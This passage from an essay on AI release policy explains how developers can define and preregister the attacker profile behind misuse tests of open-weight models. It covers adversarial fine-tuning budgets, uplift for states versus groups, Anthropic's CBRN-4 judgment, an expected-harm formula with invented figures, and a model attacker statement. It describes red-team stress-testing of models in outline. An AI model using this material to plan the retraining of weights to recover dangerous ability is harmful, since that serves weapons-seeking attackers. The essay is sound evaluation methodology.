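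However, nobody can show that $3 million is the right figure. Wallace and colleagues didn't derive their seven-figure budget from any known group, and they left out cases like METR's biology start-up. A developer can make the choice less arbitrary by estimating the budget at which the model would cross the limit. If each doubling of the group's spending adds 2 points, the model would gain the missing 3 points after one and a half doublings, at a total budget of about $8.5 million. Readers who think a plausible group could spend $10 million can then see that the test result doesn't rule out danger from that group.

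#### What the state's score supports

The state's result is well above the limit, but most of that ability does not come from the release:

> "A government laboratory with a state's resources solved 63 problems with the model and 61 with a model of its own."

The inference rules apply to what an attacker can do with the model, but not to uplift, because a stronger attacker can also do more without the model. Even without the weights, this state can do almost everything the developer fears. If the developer applied its limit to the state's total score, it could never publish anything, and withholding the weights would lower that score by only two problems out of 63.

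The result doesn't show that the group could reach 63 either, because one attacker's success shows only what attackers at least as strong could do.

States also differ widely in what they can do. Suppose another state has good biologists and laboratories but few engineers who can train large models. It solves 35 problems with the older open model and 52 with the new one, a gain of 17, compared with a gain of 2 for the stronger state. A developer that tests only for the most powerful state may therefore miss the one that would benefit most from the release.

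### Anthropic's statement about state programmes

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, a model crosses the company's CBRN-4 threshold if it can substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might do this by designing new weapons, speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed CBRN-4, but called this conclusion "less clear for Opus 4.6 than we would like". It added that a clear conclusion about the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" under its current approach. Zhang summarises this as Anthropic being unable to confidently rule out such help. That is stronger than the card's wording, since Anthropic did make a judgement, though with doubts.

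In one of Anthropic's trials, experts with doctorates had three days to write a detailed protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. In another trial, twenty molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. The half with the model scored about twice as high as the half with only the internet, though the graders rated no plan as both highly creative and likely to work. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to probe the model. It ran these tests on an earlier version without safety training, so refusals did not limit the results.

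Under the inference rules, 6.6 errors is weak evidence about what a state could do. A programme with hundreds of specialists, its own laboratories and several years might find and correct mistakes that defeated one person in three days. It might also succeed without the model, so the trial leaves uncertain both what a state could achieve and how much the model would help.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for its doubts. It has a limited understanding of the attackers and of which capabilities matter to them, partly because access to information is restricted. Its card also describes the attacker inconsistently, as "sophisticated state-level actors or teams with similar resources" in one passage and as moderately resourced state programmes in another. Judging by the invented example, the sophisticated states could be those that would gain least from a release, and the moderately resourced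 ones those that would gain most.

The people in these trials used Opus 4.6, a hosted model, without retraining it. For an open-weight model of similar ability, the testers would also have to estimate what capabilities a state could add by training the model on its own data, which would make a clear conclusion even harder to reach.

### Why the strongest attacker need not cause the most harm

Total harm also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much the model helps each time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from each type of attack by multiplying the yearly number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

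*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for nine kinds of cyberattack, but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. In the method described in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the analyst first estimates each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimates how AI changes it.

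For a particular type of attacker, let *n* be the number who could try and *q* the chance that one of them tries in a given year. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the chances of success without and with the release, and *h* the harm from one success. If the release doesn't change how many people try, it adds an expected yearly harm of

*n* × *q* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

The figures in this table are invented, and a success does the same harm in every column.

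| | Hobbyists | Groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who could try | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Chance that one tries in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected attempts a year | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success without the release | 0.01% | 2% | 60% |
| Chance of success with the release | 0.02% | 2.5% | 61% |
| Added successes a year | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The release adds five times as much expected harm through groups as through states, even though a state that tries is far more likely to succeed. Groups are more numerous and make more attempts in total, and the states hardly needed the model. Hobbyists contribute the least added harm because their chance of success is tiny even after the release doubles it.

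The hobbyist's chance of success stays small because an attack requires several things to go right. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each necessary stage. Suppose a hobbyist has a 5% chance of making a sound plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 2% chance of doing the laboratory work. The overall chance of success is then 0.01%. A model that doubles the chance of a sound plan raises the overall chance to 0.02%. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would raise it only to 0.2%, unless it also helped with the materials or the laboratory work.

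#### How far to trust the calculation

Nobody knows most of these numbers, and the ranking depends on them. If states were ten times as likely to try, or if their attacks did ten times as much harm, they would contribute twice as much as groups. Hobbyists would contribute twice as much as groups if one in 5,000 tried each year.

The release may also encourage more people to try. If it doubled both the number of hobbyist attempts and each attempt's chance of success, expected successes would rise from 0.001 to 0.004 a year, an increase three times the figure in the table.

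Researchers who have attempted estimates are cautious about them. Anterola and colleagues describe the parameter values in their hacking model as their own illustrative assumptions. In biology, they found too little evidence to propose a number. Cybercrime incidents are common, but the estimate they cite for worldwide damage is still very uncertain, at $500 billion a year with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

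Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates on one of their scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, than about the chances of success. A worst-case test does not measure those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their study.

Across their nine scenarios, AI also did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse, which is evidence against any general rule about who benefits most. In the invented example, the difference shrinks as the attacker gets stronger, but that is only one possible pattern.

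Open weights add another unknown. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from AI by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through a company's servers and lower for restricted access, and it can be higher for open weights. In the simplest version of their formula, the same factor applies to every kind of attack. But published weights probably help a group that wants to retrain the model far more than they help a state with a comparable model of its own. A more detailed version allows a separate factor for each type of attack, which would suit this problem better, but someone would have to estimate each one.

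The calculation still helps show what a disagreement is about. Two people who disagree about a release may agree on the test score and differ only on how many groups would ever try. It also shows why a developer can't test only the strongest attacker and assume that this covers the greatest risk. But the calculation is not good enough to justify a release by showing that expected harm is below some figure.

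### Registering the attacker before the test

If the group in the example had solved 55 problems, the developer might decide afterwards that $1 million was a more realistic budget than $3 million and report a lower score from earlier in training.

To prevent this, Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they worry about in their safety policies, using all six of his attributes. The report on each new model would explain how the tests matched those descriptions. An independent body would audit both documents and record each description, with a date, in a public registry before anyone knows the results. He compares this registry to the American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials, and argues that medicine and economics adopted such advance commitments because reported results were biased without them.

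Readers can judge a change to a test's warning threshold only if the developer publishes both the old and new numbers, as Anthropic did for its virus trial. In earlier rounds, it had registered an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important warning sign. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, after further analysis and expert advice, because it thought the stricter standard better reflected how hard it is to turn a protocol into laboratory work. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors, but a later model whose users averaged 3 errors would set off the old warning and not the new one.

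Registering thresholds only inside the company, as OpenAI did for biology, doesn't allow this. METR thinks developers should ideally publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Since new tests make this difficult, it suggests a compromise in which developers update the thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

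Zhang's proposal rests on an analogy, and nobody has tried it on AI tests. A dated profile shows when the developer chose the attacker, but not whether the choice was reasonable. A company could register a weak attacker, such as a student with a laptop, or run private tests first and register a profile it already knows the model will pass. The proposed audit would catch neither problem, because it would check only that the developer had addressed every attribute and followed its own plan.

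Strict registration could also make a test worse. If the testers discover a better attack halfway through, they should use it even though it isn't in the plan. A sensible rule would forbid them to weaken the attacker but let them strengthen it at any time, as long as they also report the result for the original profile.

A rival's new model or a newly published dataset can undermine a claim about an open-weight model even when the developer has released and changed nothing. Zhang argues that his audits leave no gap in which standards could slip, but they would miss these outside changes because they take place when a developer changes its policy or releases a model.

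Some of the profile may be too sensitive to publish, and Zhang accepts that the registry would have to omit parts. The developer could still publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full document that changes if anyone alters the text. An auditor who later sees the document can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

### A model attacker statement

This statement is for the group in the invented example. The developer would register everything except the entries marked "afterwards" before testing begins.

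| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a well-resourced group use the model to solve more than 50 of 100 problems in planning laboratory work? |
| Who modifies the model | Ten people, including four who can build and repair reinforcement-learning systems and two with doctorates in microbiology |
| Who uses it | The two microbiologists, with a rented laboratory |
| Budget and date | 1 million H100-hours at $3 an hour on 7 October 2026, including failed runs; $300,000 for specialists, software and other models |
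| Time | Six months |
| Starting point | The weights as released |
| Data | 20,000 published papers, all public question sets, 5,000 exercises written by specialists, and closed models' answers to harmless requests; none of the developer's private data |
| Test team | Eight of the developer's engineers and two outside microbiologists; a separate outside team of six with the same budget |
| Tools | Web search, a command line, a custom scaffold, any open model, and three named closed models with their safeguards on |
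| Exclusions | States; companies that retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result; laboratory work itself |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the model solves more than 50 problems, when the budget runs out, or when doubling the training adds less than 1 point for each of three different methods |
| Expiry | 7 April 2027, or earlier if the cost of the same training halves, someone publishes a modified version that solves more than the testers' best, or a relevant private dataset becomes public |
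| Afterwards: resources used | Money, GPU hours, weeks and training rounds for each team, and the share of hidden ability each recovered in practice |
| Afterwards: result | The best score from either team, the score of the best alternative under the same attack, and any departures from the plan |

Under the stopping rule, a team can stop early after a success because that settles the question. A team that stops below the limit without a success needs a reason other than disappointing results.

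The expiry entry covers events outside the developer's control, unlike the reasons for retesting that Tse and colleagues list. People will still have the weights when the claim expires, so anyone approving the release should also consider what a stronger attacker might do with the model after that date.

### Faults a reviewer should look for

The most common mistake is probably drawing a conclusion about more attackers than the test profile covers. For example, a developer might test a model against a single group with $3 million, then write that the model is safe against "malicious actors". A reviewer can check for this by naming a few specific attackers, such as the lone virologist, and seeing whether the table of inference rules covers them.

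Other faults take more digging:

- The testers had less than the attacker. The profile gives the attacker $3 million and six months, but the team spent $200,000 in five weeks. The result then covers attackers with $200,000 and five weeks.
- The testers had more than the attacker, and the result was alarming. Private data or internal software may explain the high score, so the developer should repeat the attack without them.
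- Low scores mix refusals with inability. METR asked OpenAI for refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and for a breakdown of which failures were refusals. Without these figures, a model that declines to answer can look like one that doesn't know.
- The test spent the attacker's time on something else. Zhang points out that people taking part in a trial may spend the first part of it learning how the set-up works. In a three-day trial, half a day of this is a sixth of the total, while an attacker with six months would hardly notice it.
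- The outside review had a narrow remit, as METR's did. A reviewer reading such a report should ask what the experts would have recommended with more time, and whether the company could stop them from publishing it.
- The profile or the limit changed after testing began. There may be a good reason, but the developer should give the result under both versions.
- An attribute is missing. Readers tend to assume that a blank entry doesn't matter, although a missing time limit or an unstated list of tools can change the score more than the budget does.

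When a reviewer finds one of these faults, the developer can often keep the score and rewrite the claim to describe the attacker the testers actually simulated. If the corrected claim is too narrow to cover any attacker the developer was worried about, the developer needs another test before it publishes the weights.
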